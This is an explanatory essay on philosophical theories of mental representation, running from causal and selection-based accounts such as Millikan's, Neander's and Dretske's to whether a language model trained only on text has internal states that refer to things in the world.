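In 2002, the American philosopher Jesse Prinz combined an idea like Dretske's with one like Fodor's. He held that HORSE represents horses only if horses covary with the concept by law and a horse was the concept's first cause. On his definition, quoted in Artiga (2012), horses covary with HORSE when, other things being equal, they cause it in all nearby possible worlds where the person has the concept. A nearby possible world is roughly a way things could easily have been. The definition doesn't require a horse to be probable when someone thinks HORSE, so the figure of 31% is not a problem for it.

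If the child's first encounter was with a horse, the concept doesn't represent cows, because no cow was its first cause. Prinz needs to identify only the beginning of the learning period, not its end as Dretske does.

But this makes the concept's content depend too much on the first encounter. If the concept begins with whatever first fires the detector, it has a 69% chance of beginning with a cow. Prinz could then say that the content is *cow*, which makes every later response to a horse an error. Or he could say that cows, which fire the detector only 10% of the time, don't covary with it well enough, so the concept has no content. Neither seems right for a child whose detector fires at nine out of ten horses but happened to fire first at a cow.

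Even when a horse is the first thing to cause the concept, Prinz's condition doesn't fully settle what the concept represents. The first horse was also a mammal, and it was a horse-or-cow, since every horse is a horse or a cow. To exclude the disjunction, Prinz needs a further reason why *horse-or-cow* isn't an acceptable content. The first horse also produced a first image on the retina, so his condition doesn't determine whether the concept represents the near cause or the distant one.

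### The strongest response

On Robert Rupert's best-test theory (1999), a person's symbol refers, roughly, to the natural kind whose members have been most efficient at causing it over that person's whole history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has met three kinds of thing. Members of the first kind triggered a certain symbol on four of six occasions, members of the second on three of three, and members of the third on one of four. The symbol refers to the second kind, although the first triggered it more times.

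In the horse example, Rupert's theory gives *horse* because 0.90 is higher than 0.10. He restricts the theory to natural kinds, partly because he thought he needed the restriction to exclude disjunctions. Adams and Aizawa (2017), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, doubt that he needs it for this, and the arithmetic supports them in this example. The figure for "horse or cow at dusk", 0.138, is an average of 0.90 and 0.10, weighted by how common each animal is, so it can't be higher than 0.90.

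The restriction does exclude some other candidates. Suppose that two thirds of the horses stand in good light and fire the detector 99% of the time, while the rest fire it 72% of the time. Horses as a whole still fire it 90% of the time, but "horse in good light" is a better match than "horse". Rupert can exclude it because it isn't a natural kind. The drawback is that his theory doesn't apply to DOORKNOB.

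Rupert counts only what has actually happened to a person, so an electrode that could trigger a concept but is never inserted doesn't matter. This doesn't rule out every odd cause. A small child may think PIG whenever an adult asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" and may often fail to recognize a real pig. If questions count as a linguistic natural kind, as they may, then on Rupert's theory the child's concept refers to the question. The theory also needs some rule about small samples. If a child has met one zebra and thought HORSE, zebras have caused that thought one time out of one. If horses have caused it nine times out of ten, HORSE would refer to zebras.

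Marius Usher, in 2001, and Chris Eliasmith, in 2005, proposed statistical theories that don't have Rupert's restriction to natural kinds. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, explain that both look for the property *X* with the highest value of

log [P(firing | *X*) / P(firing)].

With base-2 logarithms, horses score 5.0, cows at dusk 1.8, and the disjunction 2.3, so the content is *horse*. Since P(firing) is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on P(firing | *X*), and Rupert's theory gives the same ranking of the kinds it covers. Because the measure is symmetrical, a horse and a firing each make the other 31 times as probable, so a firing raises the probability of a horse from 0.01 to 0.31. This shows why a rare animal can be the content even though a common one causes most firings.

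Both theories run into trouble with near causes. Let *I* be a horse-like image on the retina, and suppose that an animal can affect the detector only through the image. Then

P(firing | horse) = P(firing | *I*) × P(*I* | horse) + P(firing | no *I*) × P(no *I* | horse).

The chance that a horse causes a firing is another weighted average, so it is lower than the chance that the image does, unless horses always produce the image. If the image always fires the detector and nothing else does, the image raises the chance of a firing 34-fold, compared with 31-fold for horses. A good detector makes this gap small, but the image still raises the chance more, so the content is the image.

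Roche and Sober asked whether any theory that used only causes and probabilities could avoid both problems. They tested eight simple theories and 240 combinations of them. Their tests were lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities. None of the theories passed both tests.

One of the eight ranks highest whatever is most probable given a firing. It can rank horses above images, because horses produce different images on different occasions and each image may account for only a small share of the firings. But it always ranks "horse or cow" above "horse". Usher's and Eliasmith's measures can avoid that problem, but they have trouble ranking horses above images.

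Roche and Sober found one formula outside the original set that passes both tests. It scores each property by P(*X* | firing)² − P(*X*)². They don't recommend it, as there is no obvious reason to square the probabilities, and it fails when both disjuncts make a firing more probable. Both do in the horses and cows example, where the formula gives 0.10 for horses, 0.44 for cows at dusk and 0.96 for the disjunction.

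### More natural properties

If probabilities aren't enough to determine what a concept represents, perhaps some properties are better candidates than others independently of the probabilities. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed this in the 1980s. On his view, things that share a natural property really resemble each other. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in those terms. If two properties fit a person's behaviour and surroundings equally well, the more natural one is the more eligible content for the person's concept.

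Lewis's proposal helps with several cases that causation leaves open. Horses resemble each other more than they resemble cows at dusk, so *horse* is a better candidate than *horse or cow at dusk*. It is also a better candidate than *horse in good light*, which needs a longer definition. It is less clear whether the proposal rules out near causes, such as the images that horses produce, but these images vary with distance, angle and colour, so they may have little in common apart from coming from horses. The proposal also rules out grue and doorknobs-until-Monday.

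Naturalness can't replace the statistics, however, because cows are just as natural as horses. If we rule out the disjunction and then choose the animal that causes the most firings, we get *cow*. To get *horse*, we also need to compare how strongly each animal affects the detector, as Rupert, Usher and Eliasmith do. Lewis's proposal helps their measures most, since it may exclude the images and narrow properties they wrongly favour. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds already excludes some of these.

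Other cases remain open. Having a heart and having kidneys seem about equally natural, and it isn't obvious whether *horse* is more natural than *mammal*. With doorknobs, the proposal may favour the wrong property. Being round and shiny is a matter of shape and reflected light, while being a doorknob depends on what people made a thing for, so a definition in terms of physics would surely be much longer for doorknobs than for round, shiny things. Lewis could reply that adults apply the concept to lever handles but not to a brass ball, so only *doorknob* fits their behaviour. But then the adults' behaviour settles the matter rather than naturalness, and a child who has met only round, shiny doorknobs may not yet behave in a way that distinguishes being a doorknob from being round and shiny.

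### Content and acquisition from instances

A causal theory could give every concept the right content and still not explain why people acquire concepts from the things they apply to. Fodor's theory doesn't explain this because he deliberately leaves out a concept's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees only foxes and ends up with a symbol for dogs. This would be a strange way to learn, but if the symbol now has the right connection to dogs, it means *dog*. Usher's and Eliasmith's measures likewise depend on how a state responds to things, not on where it came from. Appealing to naturalness doesn't help, since being a horse is just as natural a property for someone who got the concept from a pill.

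On Rupert's theory, a symbol can refer only to a kind that has actually triggered it, so some connection with experience is necessary. But the encounters that determine what it refers to can come long after the person acquired the symbol. For example, a bump on the head might produce a symbol, and years of meeting horses might then make it refer to horses.

On Prinz's theory, a concept can't be about horses unless a horse first caused it, so the match between what a concept is about and what first caused it is built in. This may explain the match too easily. Both of Antony's toddlers who get BUMP from a bump on the head meet Prinz's conditions, since in each case a bump first caused the state and the state covaries with bumps. But the match was luck for only one of them, and Prinz's theory doesn't account for that difference. The theory also has to be extended to cover PROTON and UNICORN,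 which people acquire without meeting a proton or a unicorn.

Dretske comes closest to explaining why lessons with birds produce BIRD and not GIRAFFE. He holds that the examples a child learns from determine what the concept represents, and that the teacher's corrections help shape a structure that keeps responding to the same kind of thing. He applies this only to elementary concepts that people learn from examples, so PROTON, when learned from a textbook, isn't a counterexample. But he doesn't explain how examples and corrections produce a structure that picks out birds, and writes that, as far as he is concerned, this is "a miracle". In later work he tried to explain it by proposing that learning recruits states that already indicate something useful.

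## Selection by evolution and by learning

Dretske's later proposal relies on functions. Just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, a brain state might have the function of indicating horses even when a cow triggers it. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about which of a state's functions determines its content, and about how far learning, as well as evolution, can give brain states functions.

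Functions help where information alone can't show that someone has made a mistake. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare someone who sees normally with someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches to the left for things on the right, so it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But both people's visual states vary with the scene equally reliably, so they carry the same amount of information about it. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), most philosophers of cognitive science agree that a causal or informational link isn't enough to give a state content. The guiding idea is that states also acquire functions through selection, learning or both.

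### How a function allows for error

The philosopher Karen Neander gave an influential definition of function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Roughly, a body part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped those ancestors, so only pumping is a function. Functions can also be lost. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight, so some theorists count only recent selection.

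On this definition, the function comes from the history of the type and not from what an individual part does now. Suppose that evolution had favoured horse detectors because they indicated horses. A firing caused by a cow at dusk would then be an error, even if cows caused most of the firings. In the earlier example, horses caused a firing on 0.9% of occasions and cows on 2%. If finding a horse is worth *B* to the animal and a false alarm costs it *C*, the detector does more good than harm when

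0.009 × *B* > 0.020 × *C*,

which means that a horse has to be worth more than about 2.2 times the cost of a false alarm. Selection can favour such a detector because of the horses, although it is wrong more than two thirds of the time.

This doesn't yet explain why the detector's function is to indicate horses rather than images of horses. Dretske raised a similar problem in 1986 with some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Oxygen is deadly to these bacteria, and the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets because they led bacteria away from oxygen, but they did that by responding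 to the field.

### What the frog's brain represents

Most of the debate has been about frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are often flies. It will also snap at a dark pellet flicked past it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the frog's brain state represents.

Ruth Millikan's answer starts from what the users of the state need. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn other beavers, which dive for cover. Diving uses energy, and it helped past beavers only when there was danger nearby, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that controls the tongue. Its function is to get food. When it succeeded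 in past frogs, and so helped them survive, there was food where the tongue went. The state therefore means that there is frog food there.

Neander holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system was selected to respond to by producing that state. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some animals have. Frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured them for that. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, because such things were often food. So the frog's perceptual state means that something small, dark and moving is there.

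| What the frog snaps at | Millikan: "frog food" | Neander: "something small, dark and moving" |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct |
| A dark pellet | Error | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Error | Error |

Healthy frogs don't usually make the mistake in the last row, but frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, do. Neander's theory therefore allows for error, but not the kind most people have in mind.

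Both theories can explain why the frog's state does not represent an image on the retina. Millikan can point out that images on the retina have never provided frogs with food. Under a condition Neander adds to her theory, the state represents the moving thing because selection favoured responding to light from the fly as a means of responding to the moving thing, and not the other way round.

One objection to Millikan is that her theory makes contents too specific. Eating a fly didn't help a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the frog's state means *uninfected food with no crow around*. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing states with that content only if it received signals carrying that information, which it doesn't. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the producer can detect, which brings her view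 closer to Neander's.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, show how the theories differ. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that a place is free of snorf, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state means red, which seems more sensible here.

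However, Neander's theory covers only perception. Nothing that happens tomorrow can cause a thought about tomorrow, so the concept TOMORROW must get its content in another way. For doorknobs, the two approaches may be right about different states in the same child. An early visual state could represent something round and shiny, because that is what it responds to. A later state that guides the child's hand could represent something that opens a door, because the hand movement achieves something only if the object does open a door.

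### Properties that always went together

Fodor thought that a history of selection could never pick out one content. If all the flies a population of frogs ever met were small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things they met were flies, then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. The history gives no reason to prefer one description of the function over the other, yet snapping at a pellet is a mistake only if the function is to snap at flies.

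Neander raised a related problem that arises even if the properties don't always occur together. She imagines antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered form helped them take up more oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. All of these effects helped the trait spread, so they all seem to belong to its function. The frog's detector likewise spread because it responded to small, dark, moving things, helped the frog catch them, and provided it with food.

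Millikan and Neander each have a rule for choosing among these effects. Neander's rule answers Fodor's version of the problem well, because a thing's darkness affects a frog's eye while its being a fly doesn't. Frogs' eyes would have responded to pellets in the same way even if no frog had ever met a pellet. Millikan's rule picks out food because only food explains why snapping helped frogs to survive. But the two rules give different contents for the same frog with the same ancestors, so the history of selection doesn't settle the content unless we also have a reason to prefer one rule. Neander appeals to scientific explanations of vision, in which the brain works out a thing's visible features before its deeper properties. Millikan thinks the important thing to explain is how representations help their users to succeed.

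Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into *small, dark, moving frog food*. Manolo Martínez looks for the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, which gives something like *fly*. Karl Bergman accepts that the frog's state has no precise content, but compares this to ordinary vagueness and argues that it need not extend to human beliefs. Imprecise content is easier to accept for a frog, which does little with the state except snap, than for a person, who can discover and report that the supposed fly was a pellet.

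### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks into Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice no difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on a history of selection, he has no beliefs and his words aren't about anything, which most people find hard to accept.

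Some defenders of selection theories, including Millikan and Neander, accept the result and try to explain why it seems wrong. Neander points out that it also seems obvious that Swampman's eyes are for seeing. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye arises without selection, so we habitually infer functions from appearances, and this misleads us in an imaginary case. Similarly, someone in 1700 might have imagined water with a different chemical make-up, but if water is H2O, no such water could have existed.

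David Papineau replies that selection theories are claims about what representation is in the actual world, so it doesn't matter to them if a merely possible creature could represent things in some other way. Peter Schulte objects that this concedes too much, because a theory that reduces having content to having a certain history can't allow content without that history, even in a merely possible creature.

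Another option is to define function without appealing to history. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something, roughly, if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes then have functions from the start, and his brain states can have contents. But critics have heavily attacked this as a theory of function.

Swampman is an extreme version of the person who gets DOORKNOB from a blow to the head. Both have a state that responds to doorknobs but didn't come from encounters with them. Fodor counts the state as a concept of doorknobs, whereas a selection theorist must say that it doesn't represent doorknobs yet. The selection theorist's view makes the match between a concept and its source less mysterious, since a state can't be about doorknobs without a suitable history. But if someone woke up after an accident able to find, draw and describe doorknobs,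 it would be strange to deny that they could think about doorknobs.

### Selection within a lifetime

Doorknobs are too recent for evolution to have selected a state for indicating them. Critics such as Christopher Peacocke object more generally that selection theories might explain thoughts about food, shelter and mates, but not thoughts about things that never affected survival. One response is that a learned state can get its function from the mechanism that produced it, and another is that learning is itself a kind of selection.

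Millikan develops the first response with the example of an octopus, whose skin-colouring mechanism evolved to hide it. When the octopus settles on a seabed unlike any its ancestors knew, the new pattern on its skin has the function of hiding it on that particular seabed. Similarly, evolution may have favoured a mechanism for learning to recognize faces. When someone meets a new neighbour, this mechanism produces a state whose function is to recognize that neighbour, even though none of the person's ancestors met the neighbour.

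Millikan's theory explains simply why people get the concept DOORKNOB from meeting doorknobs. The learning mechanism has the function of producing concepts of the things a person meets, and it does so when it works properly. But this requires evolution to have given us a mechanism whose function covers doorknobs as well as faces and animals. And since every dog is also an animal, the mechanism's own principles must determine whether meeting dogs produces DOG or ANIMAL. On Millikan's theory, such principles exist, but psychologists have to find out what they are.

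Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* develops the other response. Imagine a young jay that eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and afterwards leaves monarchs alone. Dretske's account would go like this:

1. Before the jay has any trouble, a state in its brain already occurs when there is a monarch in front of it. The state indicates monarchs but doesn't stop the jay from eating them.
2. The jay eats a monarch and becomes ill.
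3. Learning connects the state to a new response, so that the jay now turns away when the state occurs.
4. Learning made this connection because the state indicated monarchs. A state that indicated sunshine would have been no help.

The state now has the function of indicating monarchs. If a harmless butterfly with similar wings sets it off, the jay has made a mistake. The account also explains why a state's content affects behaviour. The state controls the jay's actions because of what it indicated.

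This improves on Dretske's earlier theory, in which a state's content came from whatever information it carried during a learning period. In the later theory, the content comes from the information that explains why learning gave the state control of behavior. When a child learns to open doors, the state that comes to control the child's hand is one that indicates doorknobs, because a state that indicated giraffes wouldn't have helped the child open doors. The child's encounters with doorknobs therefore give the state both its use and its content.

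But learning can recruit an indicator only if one already exists, and the account doesn't explain where a state that responds to doorknobs comes from. It also faces Fodor's problem, since the jay's state indicated orange and black wings as well as monarchs. In 1986 Dretske had suggested that an animal represents the distant thing if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it. If a jay could also learn to recognize monarchs by their smell or flight, and these signs came to trigger the same state, then no fixed list of signs would cover everything that could trigger it, and monarchs would be the only thing common to all the cases. Whether this solves the problem is controversial. The suggestion also seemed to imply that an animal couldn't misrepresent anything through an inborn sense that it couldn't extend by learning, and by 1988 Dretske no longer required such learning for every kind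 of content.

### Shea and Ryder

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that several processes can supply the functions that content depends on. He calls an outcome a task function if a system produces it robustly and one of three processes has stabilized it. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also responds to light just barely does. The three stabilizing processes are natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival, as when an animal that keeps finding food lives to look for it again. Shea also allows designers to provide functions.

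Finally, the system must produce the outcome through internal states that are usefully related to the world. Some of these states correlate with things, while others resemble a map because the relations among them match relations among things. A state's content comes from the relation that helps explain how the system succeeds.

A child who can open many doors from different positions has achieved a robust outcome, and the reward of getting into the next room stabilizes it. If a brain state's correlation with doorknobs partly explains the child's success, then the state represents doorknobs. The correlation isn't an accident, because the doorknobs that set off the state also provided the feedback that stabilized the child's response to it. This account works less well for the concept GIRAFFE, which many children get from picture books. The only feedback may come from adults who say "yes,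 that's a giraffe", and then the explanation depends on the adults already having the concept.

Shea's theory also gives a more moderate verdict on Swampman. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that, on this theory, he has no settled contents when he first appears but can acquire them as he deals with the world and learns from the results. They think this matters for language models too, since it means a system without an evolutionary past could still acquire representations through learning. Some critics complain that Shea's requirements are too weak. The theory seems to imply that many plants and bacteria have representations, and Tyler Burge has argued that describing such simple organisms in this way explains nothing.

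Dan Ryder's 2004 theory describes a mechanism by which a cell could come to respond to the right thing, which the other accounts largely leave out. He relies on a model of a common type of cell in the brain's cortex. The cell receives its inputs along several branches, and each branch adjusts its connections until its contribution to the cell's activity agrees with those of the others. Because the branches receive different inputs, their contributions can agree reliably only if they respond to things in those inputs that vary together.

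Suppose one branch of a cell receives signals from the eyes and another from the ears. When a dog is nearby, a certain shape tends to occur with barking. The branches' responses can therefore match if one responds to the shape and the other to the barking, and the cell becomes tuned to dogs, the common source of both. Ryder holds that the cortex has the function of building a model of the world out of such cells, and that a cell represents the common source that explains how it became tuned. If a fox later sets the cell off, this is an error, because foxes played no part in the tuning.

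Of these accounts, this one answers the matching problem most directly. It says that the cell comes to represent dogs because dogs produce the correlations that tune it. It also explains why the cell doesn't represent an image on the retina, since the image isn't the source of the barking. The account may also help with doorknobs. So many round, shiny things are at hand height and open doors when turned because people made them to be doorknobs, not because they are round and shiny.

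Ryder's account depends on whether real brain cells work like this, which is a question for neuroscience. It also needs a way to choose among common sources when there is more than one. The kind dog explains why the shape goes with the barking, but for a child who knows only the family dog, that dog might explain it equally well.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

If learning can give brain states functions, perhaps training can do the same for a neural network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that it can. Training tends to preserve weights that reduce error, much as evolution tends to preserve traits that improve fitness. They acknowledge that mutations are random and changes to the weights aren't, but they think this doesn't matter, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

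They seem right about randomness, which affects how variations arise and not why they last. The lack of rivals is more of a problem. Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, and some leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, which leaves no descendants. Justin Garson has proposed a looser notion, which counts a process as selection if some things persist and others don't, even if nothing reproduces. He wanted to include brain processes that keep some connections and eliminate others. But in a typical network all the weights remain, and only their values change.

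A defender could reply that the rivals are the different values that a weight might have. The slope of the loss compares the present network with networks whose weights are slightly higher or lower, although nobody builds them. For a small step,

change in loss ≈ −step size × (sum of the squared slopes).

In the toy example with the photograph of a doorknob, the slopes were −0.80 for the weight on roundness and −0.40 for the weight on shine, and the step size was 0.1. The formula predicts that the error will fall by 0.064 from changing the first weight and by 0.016 from changing the second, a total of 0.08. The actual fall was slightly smaller. Each weight therefore changed because of its effect on the error, and the weight with the larger effect changed more.

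We can also compare gradient descent with a procedure that anyone would call selection. An engineer could make a thousand copies of the network, change the weights in each copy slightly at random, keep the copy with the lowest loss, and repeat. On average, the weights would move in roughly the direction that gradient descent calculates. It would be odd if this slow method gave functions to the network's states and the faster method didn't. The defender can argue that in both histories the weights have their values because of how they affect the error. This is a better argument than saying only that both methods might end with the same weights, since Swampman has the same brain as Davidson.

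This argument doesn't apply to every weight. If a unit never activates on any training photograph, the slopes for its output weights are zero, and without a penalty such as weight decay, those weights keep their random starting values. They survive training, but not because they did anything useful. To show that a state has a function, we need to trace how it affected the loss and how those effects changed the weights.

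In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider three possible sources of the relevant purpose when an AI system applies a predicate to something: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the combined goals of the people and the system. They leave the choice open, but it can affect the predicate's content. For example, a designer might intend a network to find doorknobs, while customers keep using it because it finds anything a robot can grip.

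Even if we accept that gradient descent is selection and consider only the training, we face the same disagreement as with the frog. Suppose that all the doorknobs in the training photographs, and nothing else in them, are round and shiny, and that the trained network then classifies a brass ball as a doorknob. For Neander, what matters is what training favoured a unit for responding to. That may be roundness and shine, in which case the unit's response to the ball is correct. For Millikan, what matters is what had to be true for the later layers to succeed. That may be that the picture showed a doorknob, since only then was the label "doorknob" correct, in which case the unit has misrepresented the ball.

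### Whether selection presupposes representation

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects to selection theories and several other theories. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu defines these as states that are about something, that the system uses in a way that depends on what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards.

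Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, but argues that a selection theory applies only to a state that other parts of the system already use in the right way. In Millikan's account of the frog, for instance, a mechanism must use the visual state to guide the tongue. If using a state in this way already means treating it as a representation, the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. Wu grants that every explanation must stop somewhere. Biologists could take genes for granted when they explained inheritance, but they couldn't explain the first thing that copied itself by saying that its genes replicated.

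A selection theorist can answer that the use needn't involve representation at the start. Suppose in some ancestor of the frog, a cell that responded to moving dots happened to connect to a muscle. The cell's activity made the muscle twitch, but nothing in the animal treated that activity as a sign of anything. If the twitch sometimes brought in food, animals with the connection left more offspring. After enough generations, the connection had a function, and so, on a theory like Millikan's, the cell's activity had content.

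Wu replies to answers of this kind that a description of physical states doesn't explain why they count as representations. But selection theorists claim that having such a selection history is what makes a state a representation. Wu could reject that claim, but would then be objecting that the theory is wrong about what representation is, not that it assumes representation from the beginning.

The objection has more force against a theory of Wu's stricter kind of representation. A frog can keep snapping at pellets without its brain registering a mistake. On Millikan's theory, a history of selection might explain why the frog's response to a pellet is an error, but it doesn't explain how an animal comes to treat its own state as an error. Dretske's jay comes closer to doing this than the frog, since it changes its behaviour after a bad outcome, but whether that is enough is debatable.

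In neural networks, we can watch later layers develop a use for the activations they receive. Before training, they combine these activations more or less randomly. Training then uses the same errors to adjust both the units that come to respond to doorknobs and the weights through which later layers respond to those units, so the later layers don't need an organized way of using the units beforehand. Wu agrees that learning can produce states that capture statistical patterns without any earlier representations, but thinks it is an open question whether such states are representations in the stricter sense.

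Wu also separates the question of how representation began from the question of how a system that already has representations acquires new concepts. A child who encounters a doorknob, for example, can already see shapes and reach for things. Even if nobody can explain how the first representations arose, Dretske, Shea or Ryder could still be right about why this child acquires the concept DOORKNOB.

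## Reference in models trained on text

A language model trained only on text can explain how to fit a doorknob or why enriched uranium is dangerous. Unlike a child, though, it can't see or touch anything, so it has learned about doorknobs only from sentences about them. If a concept gets its content from dealings with the things it applies to, such a model seems to have the wrong history for representing anything except words.

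A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers transform these vectors and produce a probability for every token that might come next. In pre-training the loss is again −ln(*p*), where *p* is now the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning then rewards answers with chosen qualities such as accuracy.

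Suppose a trained model has a pattern of activations that occurs whenever the text is about uranium, even if the text mentions only yellowcake and centrifuges, and that helps the model predict what follows. This pattern might represent how the word "uranium" is distributed in text, what people believe about uranium, or the element itself. These three go together in almost every sentence the model has processed.

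### The dictionary and the octopus

The worry is older than language models. Early AI programs worked by manipulating symbols. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, could obey an instruction to pick up a big red block in a simulated world, but only because its code connected "red" and "block" to features of that world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in such a program could mean anything without people to interpret them, and called this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined a system that knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. It can learn which strings of characters follow which others, but every definition leads only to more characters, so it never connects the word for "horse" to horses.

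Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to the senses through two kinds of representation. Iconic representations preserve the shape an object projects onto the sense organs, and categorical representations keep only the features that stay the same across a category, so that the system can tell horses from other things. A system that has symbols for horses and stripes can then get one for zebras from the description "striped horse". Harnad expected neural networks to supply the sensory part.

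The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* objects that this connects symbols only to other representations. We would still need to know why the sensory representation is about horses and not images of horses, the difficulty that causal theories of content already face.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller revived Harnad's worry for language models in 2020. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) retells their story. Two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts in and answers one speaker in place of the other. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it cannot connect the signal for "coconut" to coconuts. Williams notes that Bender and Koller were asking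 whether models understand language, though the same doubt arises about what the models' internal states represent.

Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually be found out, for instance when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so a 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* supposes that the islanders may never notice the switch. This version of the story doesn't predict any failure and relies entirely on the intuition that the octopus could say all the right things while none of its states were about coconuts.

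### The argument that text is enough

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think the leading theories of content go against this intuition. They first distinguish referential grounding from four other things that people call grounding. Referential grounding is the relation that makes an internal state or a word be about something in the world, independently of an interpreter. The other four link words to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what speakers in a conversation take for granted, and to a store of facts. Each links one representation to others, so none of them explains how any representation comes to be about the world.

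Their argument, as they state it in a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, goes roughly like this:

1. A state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying the information helped the system.
2. People who perceive and act in the world write the text that models learn from. A model's states can therefore carry information about the world indirectly.
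3. Fine-tuning for accuracy keeps states that help the model give true answers, and these states help because they carry information about the world.
4. So some internal states of fine-tuned models refer to things in the world.

They claim nothing about whether the models understand language, have minds or are conscious.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use uranium as their example for premise 2. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A language model is one more link in the same chain of communication. They acknowledge that a model differs substantially from a person because it depends on such chains for everything.

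It is easier to accept that the uranium state has some link to uranium than to say what information it carries. A sounding smoke alarm carries the information that there is smoke nearby, but the uranium state doesn't carry the information that there is uranium nearby, because people mostly write about uranium when there is none around. Williams makes this point about words in general, since we often talk about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. The model can more plausibly carry general information, such as that uranium is denser than lead. If uranium were lighter, people would have written different sentences and training would have produced different weights. The weights therefore depend on the world, but not in the way a horse detector depends on the horse in front of it.

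For premise 3, the 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions that it serves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. The example is a method called direct preference optimization. Judges see two answers to a question and pick the more truthful one, and training then makes that answer more probable relative to the other. With the method's adjustable constant set to 1, the loss for a pair of answers is

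loss = −ln(*a* / (*a* + *b*)),

where *a* is the factor by which training has so far multiplied the probability of the preferred answer, and *b* is the same factor for the rejected one. Both start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. Suppose the judges prefer "uranium has 92 protons" to "uranium has 94 protons". If training raises the probability of the first answer by half and halves that of the second, the loss falls to −ln(1.5/2), or 0.29. States that helped to produce "92" now have more influence, and according to Coelho Mollo and Millière they have it because they carry information about uranium. If the model later says "94", it has made an error about uranium.

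Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that a model's links to the world could be indirect, as ours often are. But he finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a model's states are about anything, when pre-training is what makes these models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a system might produce impressive outputs without having such states.

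That reply is fair, but the uranium state existed before fine-tuning and presumably already made "92" a likely continuation. The judges may never have compared two answers about uranium, in which case it isn't clear that their choices gave this state a new function. A footnote in the 2025 version limits the claim to domains where fine-tuning emphasized accuracy. On that view, a model's states might refer to proteins but not to uranium, depending on which questions the engineers happened to choose.

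Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a model that is only pre-trained but, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned one. The two models would respond identically to every input, but any state that owed its content to fine-tuning in the fine-tuned model would lack that content in the other. Anyone who can't accept that Swampman has no thoughts is unlikely to accept this conclusion either.

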